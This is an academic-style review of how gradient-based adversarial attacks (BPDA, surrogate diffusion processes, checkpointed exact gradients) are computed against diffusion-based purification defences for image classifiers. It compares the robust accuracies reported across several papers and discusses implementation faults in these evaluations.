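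## What do surrogate backward passes replace, and what do they lose?

The adjoint method still differentiates the purifier's own denoising network, though at slightly wrong images. Attackers have also used two methods that need less computation but differentiate a different function. The backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) usually leaves the purifier out of the derivative. A surrogate process keeps the diffusion model but runs it for fewer, longer steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory.

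### The real purifier forward, the identity backward

Athalye and colleagues designed BPDA for operations such as JPEG compression or rounding each pixel to a few brightness levels. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere and jumps in between, so its derivative is either zero or undefined. But its output stays close to its input. If $g$ is the defence, then $g(x) \approx x$, and the identity function, whose derivative is 1, can take the defence's place on the backward pass. The attacker runs the image $\hat{x}$ through the real defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses it as if it were the gradient at $\hat{x}$:

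$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y)\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x L(f(x),y)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Keeping the real defence on the forward pass is important. When Athalye and colleagues used the surrogate on both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

The stand-in can be any differentiable function that resembles the defence. For example, thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues used a function that rises gradually where the real encoding jumps. Their attack lowered accuracy to 0%, while the attack the defence's designers used left it at 50%.

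BPDA with the identity as its backward pass also reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, an early purifier built on a generative model, to 9% from the 46% its designers had claimed. They had dismissed an attack on the whole system because of the computation required and vanishing gradients.

A diffusion purifier is differentiable, so attackers use BPDA on it only to save time and memory. As *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains, the attack ignores the effect of purification on the gradient. The attacker still runs all the denoising steps in the forward pass, but the backward pass covers only the classifier.

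### What the identity leaves out

Let $v$ be the classifier's gradient at the purified image and $J$ the Jacobian of the whole purifier $g$. The exact gradient is $J^{\top}v$, while BPDA with the identity gives $v$. The two are close if $J$ is close to the identity matrix. $g(x) \approx x$ does not guarantee this, because $J$ describes how the output responds to a small change in the input, not how close the output is to the input.

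For a rounding function, a surrogate slope of 1 is more useful to the attacker than the exact derivative, which is zero, because the output rises about as fast as the input over several brightness levels. A diffusion purifier, by contrast, is supposed to keep the picture and remove small changes to it, so its output can look much like its input even when most of the attacker's perturbation is gone.

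A calculation with two pixels shows the cost. Suppose the purifier preserves 95% of a change that brightens both pixels equally, but only 8% of a change that brightens one and darkens the other. These are the gradients of the Gaussian purifier for data variances of 1 and 0.01. The Jacobian is then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.515 & 0.435 \\ 0.435 & 0.515 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the classifier's gradient is $v = (1, -0.6)$, the exact gradient is $J^{\top}v = (0.254,\ 0.126)$. An attacker with the exact gradient brightens both pixels by a small step $\eta$, which raises the loss by $0.38\,\eta$. An attacker using BPDA also changes each pixel by $\eta$, but brightens the first and darkens the second. The purifier mostly erases that pattern, so the loss rises by only $0.128\,\eta$.

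Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that single BPDA steps are inexact, so the attack often needs more iterations. Averaging over many steps helps if the errors vary between steps. In the two-pixel example, though, the purifier suppresses the same pattern every time, so neither more iterations nor more noise draws would remove the error.

A learned surrogate could in principle include the purifier's response. *Keep It Real* (2025) trained a U-Net, a network that maps images to images, to imitate a diffusion purifier on the backward pass. The experiment took about 2,000 GPU hours, and the attack failed. The researchers suspect that the U-Net did not capture how much the purifier's outputs vary for the same input. They then succeeded against a defence with only nine diffusion steps by computing the gradient through all of it. Because this defence was also weaker, the two results do not isolate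 the effect of the gradient.

The adaptive attack in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) uses BPDA only for the JPEG step of a defence, which is the kind of non-differentiable operation BPDA was designed for. It computes exact gradients through every evaluation of the denoiser.

### The joint attack on ADP

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, tried to give the attacker some information about the purifier without differentiating it. Their defence, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), is a forerunner of DiffPure. It adds Gaussian noise once and then moves the image along the score, without further noise:

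$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\, s_\theta(x_{t-1})$$

It stops when the score becomes small, and averages the classifier's output over ten such runs.

Because ADP moves an image in proportion to its score, it barely alters an image whose score is close to zero. An attacker can therefore look for images that fool the classifier and that the purifier would leave alone. Yoon and colleagues' joint attack combines the two aims in one update, followed by the usual projection:

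$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \eta\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sgn}\, s_\theta(x_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(f(x_i),y)\right]$$

A second version replaces the score with the difference between the purified image and the input. Both give the attacker the direction in which the purifier would move the image but not the derivative of that movement, so the attacker still doesn't know how the purified image would change if the input changed.

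On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ADP's robust accuracy was 69.71% under BPDA, 70.61% under the joint attack with the score and 78.39% under the other version of the joint attack. The extra information did not make the joint attacks stronger than BPDA.

Yoon and colleagues' results also suggest that BPDA can overestimate robustness. They tested a version of ADP without the initial noise, which scored 76.87% under BPDA but only 47.6% under SPSA, a black-box attack. SPSA estimates a gradient by changing the input in random directions and comparing the resulting losses. It runs the whole defence each time, so its estimate includes the purifier's response. A black-box attack beating a white-box one is a standard sign of gradient masking, and BPDA's approximate gradient may have contributed to the 29-point gap here.

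With the noise restored, accuracy under SPSA rose to 80.80%, which Yoon and colleagues count in favour of adding noise. But noise also makes differences between losses less reliable, which alone could have weakened the attack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked the noisy version with a variant of PGD and averaged gradients, without BPDA, and measured 33.7% accuracy. They warn that BPDA with the identity can be weaker against defences that run many iterations.

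### How much BPDA missed

Lee and Kim made the same kind of comparison for several purifiers, including DISCO, which does not use diffusion. *DISCO* (Ho and Vasconcelos, 2022) describes a network that computes features for every pixel, then predicts each clean pixel from the features around it. Ho and Vasconcelos trained it on pairs of attacked and clean images. It is deterministic and has only 1.6 million parameters, so an attacker can easily differentiate it. They nevertheless used BPDA for their adaptive test, on the grounds that it was known to defeat most defences that transform the image.

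The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The direct-gradient figure is the lower of the results from PGD and AutoAttack.

| Defence | Under BPDA | Under the strongest direct-gradient attack | Gradient in the direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% | Exact |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% | Surrogate with 20 steps |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% | Exact |

ADP takes at most eight purification steps, so its exact gradient was available. Lee and Kim's result for ADP is almost the same as the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues found. DISCO is the clearest case against BPDA because it has no random noise to average over and no long chain of steps, yet its apparent robustness still disappeared entirely.

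The attacks differed in more than their gradients. BPDA ran for 100 updates and PGD for 200, and the figure for DISCO comes from AutoAttack. Running BPDA for longer would probably not have closed the gap, at least for ADP. When Yoon and colleagues increased the number of BPDA updates from 40 to 100, robust accuracy fell only from 70.01% to 69.71%.

### A purifier with fewer steps

DiffPure takes too many steps for the ordinary backpropagation that worked on ADP, so Lee and Kim gave the attacker a shorter surrogate process to backpropagate through. A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in many short steps or a few long ones. The surrogate starts from the same noise level as the real purifier and ends at a clean image, but it takes fewer steps and so evaluates the network fewer times.

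For $t^* = 0.1$, the count is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.001} = 100 \text{ steps in the defence}, \qquad \frac{0.1}{0.005} = 20 \text{ steps in the surrogate.}$$

Activation memory and the time for each gradient both fall to a fifth. A full PGD attack then takes 80,000 forward and 80,000 backward evaluations of the diffusion model per image, instead of 400,000 of each. Twenty steps was also the most that fit in 40 GB of memory in Lee and Kim's experiments on the number of denoising steps.

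The surrogate replaces the purifier on both the forward and backward passes, which Athalye and colleagues found harmful with their stand-ins. This is less of a problem here because the surrogate is itself a working purifier that uses the same diffusion model. After PGD finishes, the adversarial image goes through the real defence with all 100 steps, so errors in the surrogate can make the attack miss adversarial images but cannot create false successes.

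To see where the two derivatives differ, write $A_k = \beta(t_k)\left[\tfrac{1}{2}I + \partial s_\theta/\partial u\,(u_k,t_k)\right]$, so that one step of length $\Delta$ has the Jacobian $J_k = I + \Delta A_k$. Over five consecutive steps, the exact gradient uses the product

$$(I+\Delta A_{k+4})\cdots(I+\Delta A_k) = I + \Delta\,(A_k + \dots + A_{k+4}) + \text{terms in } \Delta^2 \text{ and higher},$$

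while the surrogate covers the same stretch with

$$I + 5\Delta\,\tilde{A}_k.$$

The surrogate evaluates the network's Jacobian once, at the start of the stretch, instead of five times along it. It also omits the higher terms, which describe how one step's response feeds into the next. The tilde indicates that the surrogate evaluates the Jacobian at a different image. Its longer steps and different noise draws make its path through the noisy images diverge from the purifier's.

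The size of the first two errors can be calculated from the Gaussian purifier's formulas. The values below are derivatives of the purified value with respect to the noised one, assuming Euler–Maruyama steps like DiffPure's. They are not results from Lee and Kim.

| Gradient method | Data variance 1 | Data variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, 100 steps | 0.95 | 0.081 |
| Surrogate, 20 steps | 0.94 | 0.069 |
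| Surrogate, 10 steps | 0.94 | 0.055 |
| Surrogate, 4 steps | 0.93 | 0.017 |
| BPDA with the identity | 1 | 1 |

In directions where the data vary widely, a surrogate with only four steps gives nearly the correct derivative. In directions where the data vary little, the surrogate's derivative is too small, but the true derivative is also small, so an attacker has little to gain there. BPDA treats both kinds of direction alike. At a variance of 0.001, the last of the four steps is so long that it overshoots, and the surrogate's derivative has the wrong sign.

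### What longer steps cost the attacker

Lee and Kim tested three surrogates against DiffPure, keeping the defence at 100 steps. The fewer steps the surrogate had, the weaker the attack was.

| Step size in the attack | Number of steps | Robust accuracy of DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 46.84% |
| 0.010 | 10 | 50.12% |
| 0.025 | 4 | 62.93% |

A tester with only the four-step surrogate would have overstated DiffPure's robustness by at least 16 percentage points. Going from ten steps to 20 made a much smaller difference of just over three points, and each figure has a standard deviation above one point. The attack was still improving at 20 steps, so a finer surrogate might have lowered accuracy further. The four-step surrogate still lowered accuracy far more than BPDA, which doesn't model the purifier's response and left accuracy at 81.45%.

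The loss was smaller for a deterministic purifier. Lee and Kim also tested a version of DiffPure that follows the probability flow equation, which removes noise without adding any. It ran in only ten steps, so they could compute the exact gradient. Robust accuracy was 35.96% with that gradient and 36.41% with a four-step surrogate, which is well within the variation between runs. Without fresh noise, the short and long chains follow nearly the same path from a given noisy image, which may be why the loss was so small. The surrogate also shortened this ten-step purifier much less than it shortened the random one.

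### Why a rough gradient can be enough

Because PGD uses only signs, a rough gradient can still raise the loss. Let $g_i$ be the entries of the exact gradient. If the attacker takes a small step $\eta$ using the signs of an approximate gradient, the loss changes by about

$$\eta\left(\sum_{\text{sign right}} |g_i| \;-\; \sum_{\text{sign wrong}} |g_i|\right).$$

The loss rises as long as the pixels where the approximation has the right sign account for more than half of the total gradient magnitude. An approximation can therefore be badly wrong on many unimportant pixels, or too small everywhere by the same factor, and still increase the loss. Each wrong sign makes the attack less efficient, though, and an attack limited to 8/255 may miss an adversarial image that the exact gradient would have found.

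Lee and Kim tested how much an attack weakens when its gradients come from a different sampler than the one the defence uses. They compared DDPM, which adds noise at every step, with DDIM, which adds none. Against a DDPM defence with $t^* = 0.1$, robust accuracy was 44.77% with DDPM gradients and 46.68% with DDIM gradients. Against a DDIM defence, it was 37.15% with DDIM gradients and 40.51% with DDPM gradients. Robust accuracy was therefore two or three points higher when the samplers didn't match.

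A shorter chain can even help the attacker. Gradients vary between noise draws, and averaging 20 of them may not remove the variation. Lee and Kim suggest that a surrogate reduces it because it has fewer random steps. The attacker would then get a steadier gradient with a small systematic error. Lee and Kim did not measure the variance of the gradients, but some of their results fit this explanation. At $t^* = 0.2$, adding denoising steps to the attack sometimes made it less successful. Against a defence that purified each image three times in succession, an attack that differentiated through two rounds did better than one that differentiated through all three.

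The best surrogate is therefore hard to predict, and Lee and Kim tried six against their own defence, which purifies an image in eight rounds with 470 denoising steps in total. Their strongest attack used a surrogate with three rounds and seven steps, and left a robust accuracy of 55.82%. A 20-step surrogate left 56.80%, a difference within the error, but a ten-step surrogate left 62.73%. The ten-step surrogate had only the high-noise rounds, while the two stronger ones also included rounds with less noise. Under BPDA, the same defence had a robust accuracy of 88.40%.

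## How is the exact gradient computed, and which mistakes have spoiled it?

Ordinary backpropagation through a purifier runs out of memory because it stores the activations from every denoising step. Checkpointing, a technique already used to train deep networks in 2016, avoids this by saving only the small images between steps. The backward pass then handles one step at a time, rerunning it from the saved image to recover its activations. This lets an attacker compute the exact gradient on a single graphics card.

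### Recomputing one step at a time

Write a denoising step as $u_{k+1} = \Phi_k(u_k, z_k)$, where $u_k$ is the image that enters the step and $z_k$ is the noise it adds. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Run all $N$ steps with gradient tracking switched off, so that the software discards the activations. Save each $u_k$, and save either $z_k$ or the random seed that produced it.
2. Classify the purified image $u_N$ and backpropagate through the classifier, which gives $v_N = \nabla_{u_N} L$.
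3. Load $u_{N-1}$ and run the last denoising step again, this time with gradient tracking on.
4. Multiply $v_N$ by the transposed Jacobian of that step to get $v_{N-1}$, then discard the activations.
5. Do the same for each earlier image until $v_0$ is known, and multiply $v_0$ by $\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}$ to account for the noising stage.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, obtain the product in step 4 as the gradient of a single number:

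$$v_k = J_k^{\top} v_{k+1} = \nabla_{u_k} \left\langle \Phi_k(u_k, z_k),\, v_{k+1} \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two images pixel by pixel and adding up the results. Any deep-learning library can differentiate this sum with respect to $u_k$ if $v_{k+1}$ stays fixed.

Checkpointing avoids both errors of the adjoint method because it evaluates each Jacobian at the image that entered the step and never rebuilds an image by running the equation in reverse. In the ten-step example with the drift $x - x^3$, it gives the exact derivative, 0.681, while the adjoint method gives 0.560.

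### What it costs in memory and time

At four bytes per number, 100 saved CIFAR-10 images take about 1.2 MB, or twice that if the noise is saved too. On ImageNet, 150 images of 256×256 pixels take about 118 MB. By comparison, the activations for a single step of a model for images of that size take roughly 5 GB, calculated from a measurement by Yang and colleagues.

Papers often describe the memory use of checkpointing as $O(1)$, meaning that it does not grow with the number of steps. Kang, Song and Li (2023) acknowledge in *DiffAttack* that this ignores the saved images. The omission hardly matters in practice, because the saved images take up little memory, but avoiding that storage is the adjoint method's main advantage. The adjoint method stores only the purified image, which saves about a megabyte per CIFAR-10 image compared with checkpointing, but its gradient is inexact.

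The main drawback of checkpointing is the added time. It runs every step twice, so a full PGD attack on DiffPure needs 800,000 forward evaluations of the diffusion model per test image instead of 400,000, plus 400,000 backward ones. A backward evaluation usually takes about twice as long as a forward one, so checkpointing should lengthen the attack by about a third. Du and colleagues found that the time doubled on their energy-based purifier, perhaps partly because their code also moves each saved image out of the graphics card's memory and back.

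Du and colleagues also timed three attacks on DiffPure on the same hardware. Their own attack, MEFA, uses checkpointing and took 18 minutes per CIFAR-10 image. An attack with the adjoint method took 23 minutes, and one with a surrogate process took four. They concede that larger batches might speed up the adjoint method slightly. The adjoint method would not be expected to be faster than checkpointing, since it too has to evaluate the network again at every backward step.

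Attackers can save time by processing several noise draws together. On a graphics card with 40 GB of memory, Kassis and colleagues needed about 17 seconds for an update with one draw and no longer for ten. An update with 128 draws took 53 seconds, 41 times faster than running the draws one after another. This speed-up applies to attacks on one image at a time. Older code often processes many different images together, so the gain over a full batch would be smaller. On ImageNet, one draw took 16 seconds and eight draws took 75, which is less than twice as fast as running them separately.

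Checkpointing removes the memory problem that led researchers to use BPDA, but computing the gradient still takes a long time. Kassis and colleagues argue that the extra time is unimportant because attackers can prepare their images in advance. This is reasonable for an attacker who wants to fool a deployed system with a few images, but less convincing for a tester, who has to attack hundreds of images to measure robust accuracy. At 18 minutes each, 500 images take more than six days on one machine.

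### DiffAttack and its extra loss

Kang and colleagues applied this kind of recomputation to diffusion purifiers in 2023. Their segment-wise algorithm runs the purifier forward, saves intermediate images, then recomputes and differentiates one segment of the chain at a time. They report that it used less than a tenth of the memory of an earlier attack and that its memory use did not grow with the length of the diffusion process.

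They also changed what the attacker maximises. A diffusion purifier contains thousands of network layers in succession, and Kang and colleagues expected the classifier's gradient to vanish or explode on its way back through them. They therefore added a deviated-reconstruction loss, which supplies a signal at intermediate steps as well:

$$L_{\text{dev}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\,w(t)\;\mathbb{E}\; d(x_t, x'_t)\right]$$

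Here $x_t$ is the image at time $t$ while noise is being added, $x'_t$ is the image at the same time while noise is being removed, $d$ is a distance and $w(t)$ is a weight. The attacker maximises this loss to push the denoised images away from the noised ones they should resemble. Kang and colleagues prove a bound linking the distance between the two distributions to the error of the score network. For a perturbation of a given size, a large enough distance implies that the network estimates the score badly.

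A badly reconstructed picture can still show a recognisable cat, however, so the extra loss can grow without bringing the attacker closer to a wrong label. The worry about vanishing gradients may also be overstated, because each denoising step changes the image only a little. The step's Jacobian is therefore close to the identity matrix, and a product of a hundred such matrices need not shrink to zero. In the Gaussian purifier, the derivative through all 100 steps was 0.95 in directions where the data vary widely.

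DiffAttack, which combines the new loss with the segment-wise algorithm, lowered robust accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and more than ten on ImageNet compared with earlier attacks. It reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.88%, against the 70.64% that Nie and colleagues had measured. But according to both Kassis and colleagues and Du and colleagues, DiffAttack kept the adjoint method for DiffPure and used recomputation only for purifiers built on discrete diffusion models, which define their steps directly rather than through a differential equation. If they are right, the DiffPure result is not evidence for exact gradients.

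The drop from 70.64% therefore needs another explanation. It may come from the new loss, or from the intermediate images the attack had to collect to compute that loss. If the adjoint solver restarted from those images during the backward pass, it would have had less of the path to reconstruct, much as in the version by Yeh and colleagues that calls the solver once per step. When Kassis and colleagues reran DiffAttack with exact gradients, the extra loss gave it no consistent advantage over an ordinary attack, which is evidence against vanishing gradients having been the main obstacle.

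### How MEFA compares with DiffAttack

Du and colleagues attacked with AutoAttack's version of PGD, using 100 updates, 20 draws and exact gradients of the classification loss alone. They saved the adversarial images, then classified each by averaging the classifier's output over 50 purifications. They also ran DiffAttack's code and evaluated its images the same way. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

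| Purifier | DiffAttack, as published | DiffAttack, judged over 50 purifications | MEFA, judged over 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 46.88% | 61.57% | 42.75% |
| Discrete diffusion model | 54.69% | 67.65% | 35.29% |

DiffAttack looks weaker in this re-test than in its own paper. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to how successes are counted. If an attack stops and records a success at the first misclassified purification, some successes are luck and disappear when the same image is purified again.

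Du and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to DiffAttack's gradients. The adjoint method may well explain part of it for DiffPure, but it cannot explain the 32-point gap for the discrete model, where DiffAttack did not use that method. They argue that DiffAttack's gradient is not the true one there either, because the reconstruction loss enters at several steps. But adding a loss changes the quantity the attacker differentiates, and the derivative of the new quantity can still be exact. The code excerpt they print as evidence for the discrete model covers only the initial noising stage, which it differentiates correctly. The comparison shows that MEFA was the stronger attack, but not how much of its strength came from the gradient.

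### MEFA against approximate gradients

A cleaner test in the same paper compares exact gradients with BPDA. Du and colleagues tested both on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images and the same classifier, with 20 draws per gradient and 50 purifications per verdict.

| Purifier | Robust accuracy under BPDA | Robust accuracy under PGD with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Discrete diffusion model | 76.47% | 35.48% |
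| Energy-based model with smooth activations | 49.80% | 6.08% |

In each case, BPDA overstated robustness by more than 40 points. The gap was smaller when Du and colleagues limited the overall size of the change (its $\ell_2$ norm) to 0.5 instead of limiting the change to each pixel. DiffPure's robust accuracy was then 89.80% under BPDA and 77.65% with exact gradients. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy with exact gradients was 22% for a ResNet-50 classifier and 34% for a WideResNet-50-2, below the 40.93% and 44.39% that Nie and colleagues had reported. Those exact-gradient tests used only 100 images, so their standard errors are between four and five points.

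Du and colleagues also reran the adjoint and surrogate attacks on DiffPure with PGD. The surrogate attack left accuracy at 50.59%, about nine points higher than the attack with exact gradients. This comparison makes the surrogate attack look slightly stronger than it is, because accuracy on clean images was 87.06% in its run and 93.33% in the run with exact gradients. Du and colleagues attribute the lower clean accuracy to the surrogate's use of fewer denoising steps.

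The adjoint attack left accuracy at 91.67%, barely below the accuracy on clean images and higher than under BPDA. This is hard to reconcile with the 70.64% from Nie and colleagues' own adjoint attack. The sample was also small, and the percentages fit 60 images rather than the 100 that the paper states. The result may reflect this particular rerun more than the adjoint method in general.

### When the exact gradient is no better than BPDA

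The energy-based purifier shows that an exact derivative is not always a useful one. An energy-based model assigns every image a number, the energy $U$, which is low for images that resemble its training data. The purifier repeatedly moves the image towards lower energy and adds a little noise:

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x^{(k)}) + \eta z_k, \qquad J_k = I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x^{(k)})$$

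Each step contains a gradient, so its Jacobian contains second derivatives of the network. The original defence used leaky ReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines. A network built from such functions is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and every $J_k$ is the identity matrix. An attacker who backpropagated exactly through all 1,500 steps would get the same gradient as BPDA with the identity.

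Du and colleagues therefore trained a new model with the same structure but a smooth activation function, and their figure of 6.08% is for this model. For the leaky ReLU version, the original paper had reported 54.90% under BPDA, and Du and colleagues measured 53.5%. The difference between 54.90% and 6.08% thus reflects a change of defence as well as a change of gradient, whereas the 49.80% in the table comes from the same smooth model as the 6.08%. An attacker facing the original model could keep leaky ReLU on the forward pass and use the smooth function on the backward pass, which is the kind of substitution BPDA was designed for.

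DiffPure does not have this problem because its steps contain the score network rather than that network's gradient, so the attack needs only first derivatives. The diffusion models in these tests use smooth activations anyway.

### Faults that affect attacks on DiffPure

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the second run of each step reproduces the first. Kassis and colleagues examined earlier attacks and list five faults, not all of which concern recomputation. They correct them in DiffGrad, the differentiation module of their DiffBreak toolkit. For most of the faults they measured the effect on a single CIFAR-10 image as a relative error,

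$$\frac{\|g - \tilde{g}\|_2}{\|g\|_2},$$

where $g$ is the correct gradient and $\tilde{g}$ the faulty one.

One mistake arises in tracking the current time, which the score network takes as an input. The TorchSDE library converts the starting time to its own number format and repeatedly subtracts the step size. If the checkpointing code keeps a separate count in ordinary floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two counts differ, and the attacker evaluates each Jacobian on the backward pass at the right image but a slightly wrong time. DiffGrad uses the same number format in both passes. The code printed by Du and colleagues avoids the problem by saving the time of each step along with the image and the noise.

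Kassis and colleagues found that this small mismatch pushed the gradient's relative error past 90% at $t^* = 0.03$ and to about 100% at DiffPure's usual setting of $t^* = 0.1$. They conclude that the faulty gradient is nearly perpendicular to the correct one, but this does not follow from the relative error alone. A gradient that points in the right direction but is twice as long also has a relative error of 100%, and the extra length would not affect PGD, which uses only the signs. A gradient of the correct length at an angle of 60 degrees has the same relative error, and following it would still raise the loss. The share of pixels where the gradient has the wrong sign would be a better measure of the damage.

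The effect is also surprisingly large. Over 100 steps, rounding should shift the time by well under a hundredth of a step, and a network that responds smoothly to time should give almost the same Jacobian. Kassis and colleagues attribute the error to rounding that accumulates along the path. However, the result comes from only one test image and needs confirmation before anyone uses it to explain a particular published score. Because TorchSDE is so widely used, they infer that several earlier attacks probably had this fault, but they do not establish which ones.

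A different kind of error appears in the code of DiffHammer, an attack that Wang and colleagues published in 2024. It uses a surrogate with longer steps to compute the gradient. In the surrogate process of Lee and Kim, the attacker takes these longer steps on the forward pass too, so the two passes match. Kassis and colleagues found that DiffHammer's code runs the purifier forward with short steps, saves those images, and then backpropagates through long steps starting from them. If the long steps are twice as long, the code replaces

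$$(I + \Delta A_{k+1})(I + \Delta A_k) \quad\text{with}\quad I + 2\Delta A_k.$$

The long step from $u_k$ does not produce the saved image $u_{k+2}$, but the incoming gradient is taken with respect to that image. With DiffHammer's step sizes of 0.01 forward and 0.02 backward, the relative error was about 100%.

Kassis and colleagues judged this error against a correctly implemented surrogate, which is itself an approximation. In theory, DiffHammer's version has one advantage, because it evaluates the network at images the purifier produced. Comparing both versions with the exact gradient of the short-step purifier would show which is less accurate. DiffGrad makes the choice unnecessary for most purposes because it computes the exact gradient by default, but it also includes a surrogate with matching passes.

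Attacks on DiffPure are also weaker when they average the gradient over too few noise draws. The average can be noisy even when the gradient for each draw is correct, so the problem is a shortage of computing time rather than a programming error. Kassis and colleagues found that the 10 to 20 draws typically used in earlier attacks were far too few for the average to settle. DiffGrad addresses this by purifying up to 128 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at once.

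These faults make it hard to trace a weak result to one cause. On DiffPure, robust accuracy was 14 points lower under an attack with DiffGrad than under an earlier attack by Liu and colleagues that also used checkpointing. Kassis and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in the earlier gradient computation, but they also averaged 128 draws, which could account for some of it.

### Faults that matter little for DiffPure

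Redrawing the noise on the backward pass is a nearly harmless mistake for DiffPure, because the noise a step adds does not appear in that step's Jacobian. If the attacker repeats the step with different noise, the recomputed output is wrong, but the gradient computation does not use it. The next step back starts from the saved image $u_{k-1}$, which still carries the effect of the original noise.

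This holds only if the attacker has saved the image before every step. If the code saves only every tenth image and recomputes ten steps at a time, fresh noise changes the recomputed images, and nine of the ten Jacobians are evaluated at the wrong images. Some purifiers also use random numbers in the calculation that steers the denoising, and those numbers do affect the derivative. DiffGrad handles both cases by storing the random seed from the forward pass and reproducing every draw exactly.

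A smaller source of randomness is cuDNN, the library that runs convolutions on graphics cards. It can use a different method for the same calculation when the step runs again, which changes the last digits of the result. With all the other faults corrected, Kassis and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.007% in a DiffPure gradient. Forcing cuDNN to use the same method both times reduced the error to zero. An error of this size could flip the sign of a gradient entry that is already almost zero, but the corresponding pixel hardly affects the loss.

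The remaining fault, missing guidance gradients, affects guided purifiers but not plain DiffPure. Guided purifiers compare the image with the original input during denoising, so the input influences the result at every step, not only at the start. Code that differentiates only through the chain of images misses these additional paths and returns an incomplete gradient. DiffGrad adds up the contributions from all paths.

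### Checking that the gradient is right

Kassis and colleagues verify DiffGrad by comparing each recomputed image with the one saved on the forward pass. If the two match exactly at every step, the recomputed calculation is the same as the original, and differentiating it gives the exact gradient. The check adds almost no work because the attack produces both images anyway.

However, plain DiffPure with redrawn noise would fail the check even though its gradient is correct. A guided purifier could pass with an incomplete gradient, because leaving out a path on the backward pass changes none of the images. Kassis and colleagues rely on a mathematical derivation for the guidance terms.

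Du and colleagues compared the gradients directly and found that checkpointing agreed with ordinary backpropagation to within about $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$. Ordinary backpropagation runs out of memory on long chains, so this comparison is limited to short ones. A short chain can reveal a missing path or misplaced images, but an error that builds up slowly, such as the drift between two clocks, may appear only over the full hundred steps.

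## How far did measured robustness fall when the adjoint gradient was replaced?

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure with the same version of PGD, once using adjoint gradients and once using gradients from a 20-step surrogate process. Switching to the surrogate gradients lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.38% to 46.84%. With AutoAttack instead of PGD, the drop was much smaller, and under a different perturbation limit accuracy did not drop.

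### The test on DiffPure

The purifier processed images before a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255. PGD made 200 updates per image in steps of 0.007 and averaged every gradient over 20 noise draws. Lee and Kim report means over five runs on a fixed set of 512 images. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point with adjoint gradients and 1.4 points with surrogate gradients, so random variation in the noise draws cannot explain the 27.5-point drop in measured robustness.

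The paper's text attributes the 46.84% to direct backpropagation, which readers could easily mistake for the exact gradient. Its table and appendix show that the attack backpropagated through the surrogate, with steps of 0.005 instead of 0.001. The comparison therefore shows how much more useful the surrogate was to the attacker than the adjoint method, but it does not measure the adjoint method's error.

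When the adjoint gradient was replaced, DiffPure fell behind adversarial training. In Nie and colleagues' published comparison, DiffPure was about five points ahead of the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 without extra data. Lee and Kim measured that adversarially trained model at 66.01% under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack, more than 16 points above DiffPure's 46.84%.

### The same gradients under two attacks

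Lee and Kim also ran AutoAttack with surrogate gradients. Their results and the original one from Nie and colleagues cover four combinations of attack and gradient, all with 20 noise draws.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, adjoint gradient | Robust accuracy, surrogate gradient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.64% (Nie and colleagues) | 63.60% (Lee and Kim) | 7.0 points |
| PGD | 74.38% (Lee and Kim) | 46.84% (Lee and Kim) | 27.5 points |

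PGD was almost four points weaker than AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, but nearly 17 points stronger with surrogate gradients. An attack needs both a useful gradient and a good procedure for following it. When the gradient moves many pixels the wrong way, both attacks fail on most images and a better procedure gains little, so the choice of procedure matters more once the gradient improves.

The overall fall from 70.64% to 46.84% can't be divided into fixed shares for the gradient and the attack, because the split depends on which is changed first. Changing the gradient first lowers robustness by 7 points, and then switching to PGD lowers it by another 17. Switching to PGD first makes the attack slightly weaker, so the entire fall comes from then changing the gradient.

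The 7-point difference is also less certain than the 27.5-point one because it compares results from two papers. If they used different sets of 512 images, sampling alone gives the difference a standard error of about three points. The attacks also differed, since Nie and colleagues reported the lower of the results from the standard and randomised versions of AutoAttack, while Lee and Kim ran only the randomised one. With the randomised version alone, the adjoint figure would have been 70.64% or higher, so a matched comparison could show a somewhat larger difference.

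### Why PGD did better than AutoAttack

AutoAttack is normally stronger than PGD. It beat PGD by more than two points on the adversarially trained model above, although Lee and Kim gave PGD only 20 updates there. But PGD was stronger on purifiers. ADP, an earlier purifier, kept 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack and only 33.48% under PGD. ADP's exact gradient is feasible to compute, so an imprecise surrogate can't be responsible for that gap. Lee and Kim also found that PGD's lead generally grew as the purifier added more noise, which suggests that randomness makes AutoAttack less effective.

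These results do not establish why AutoAttack was weaker than PGD. PGD had 200 updates and each part of AutoAttack only 100, which probably contributed. AutoAttack's automatic step size may also have contributed, since noise in the loss could make it shrink its steps too early. But Croce and colleagues reached 33.7% on ADP with the same automatic variant of PGD, so the automatic step size does not prevent a strong attack.

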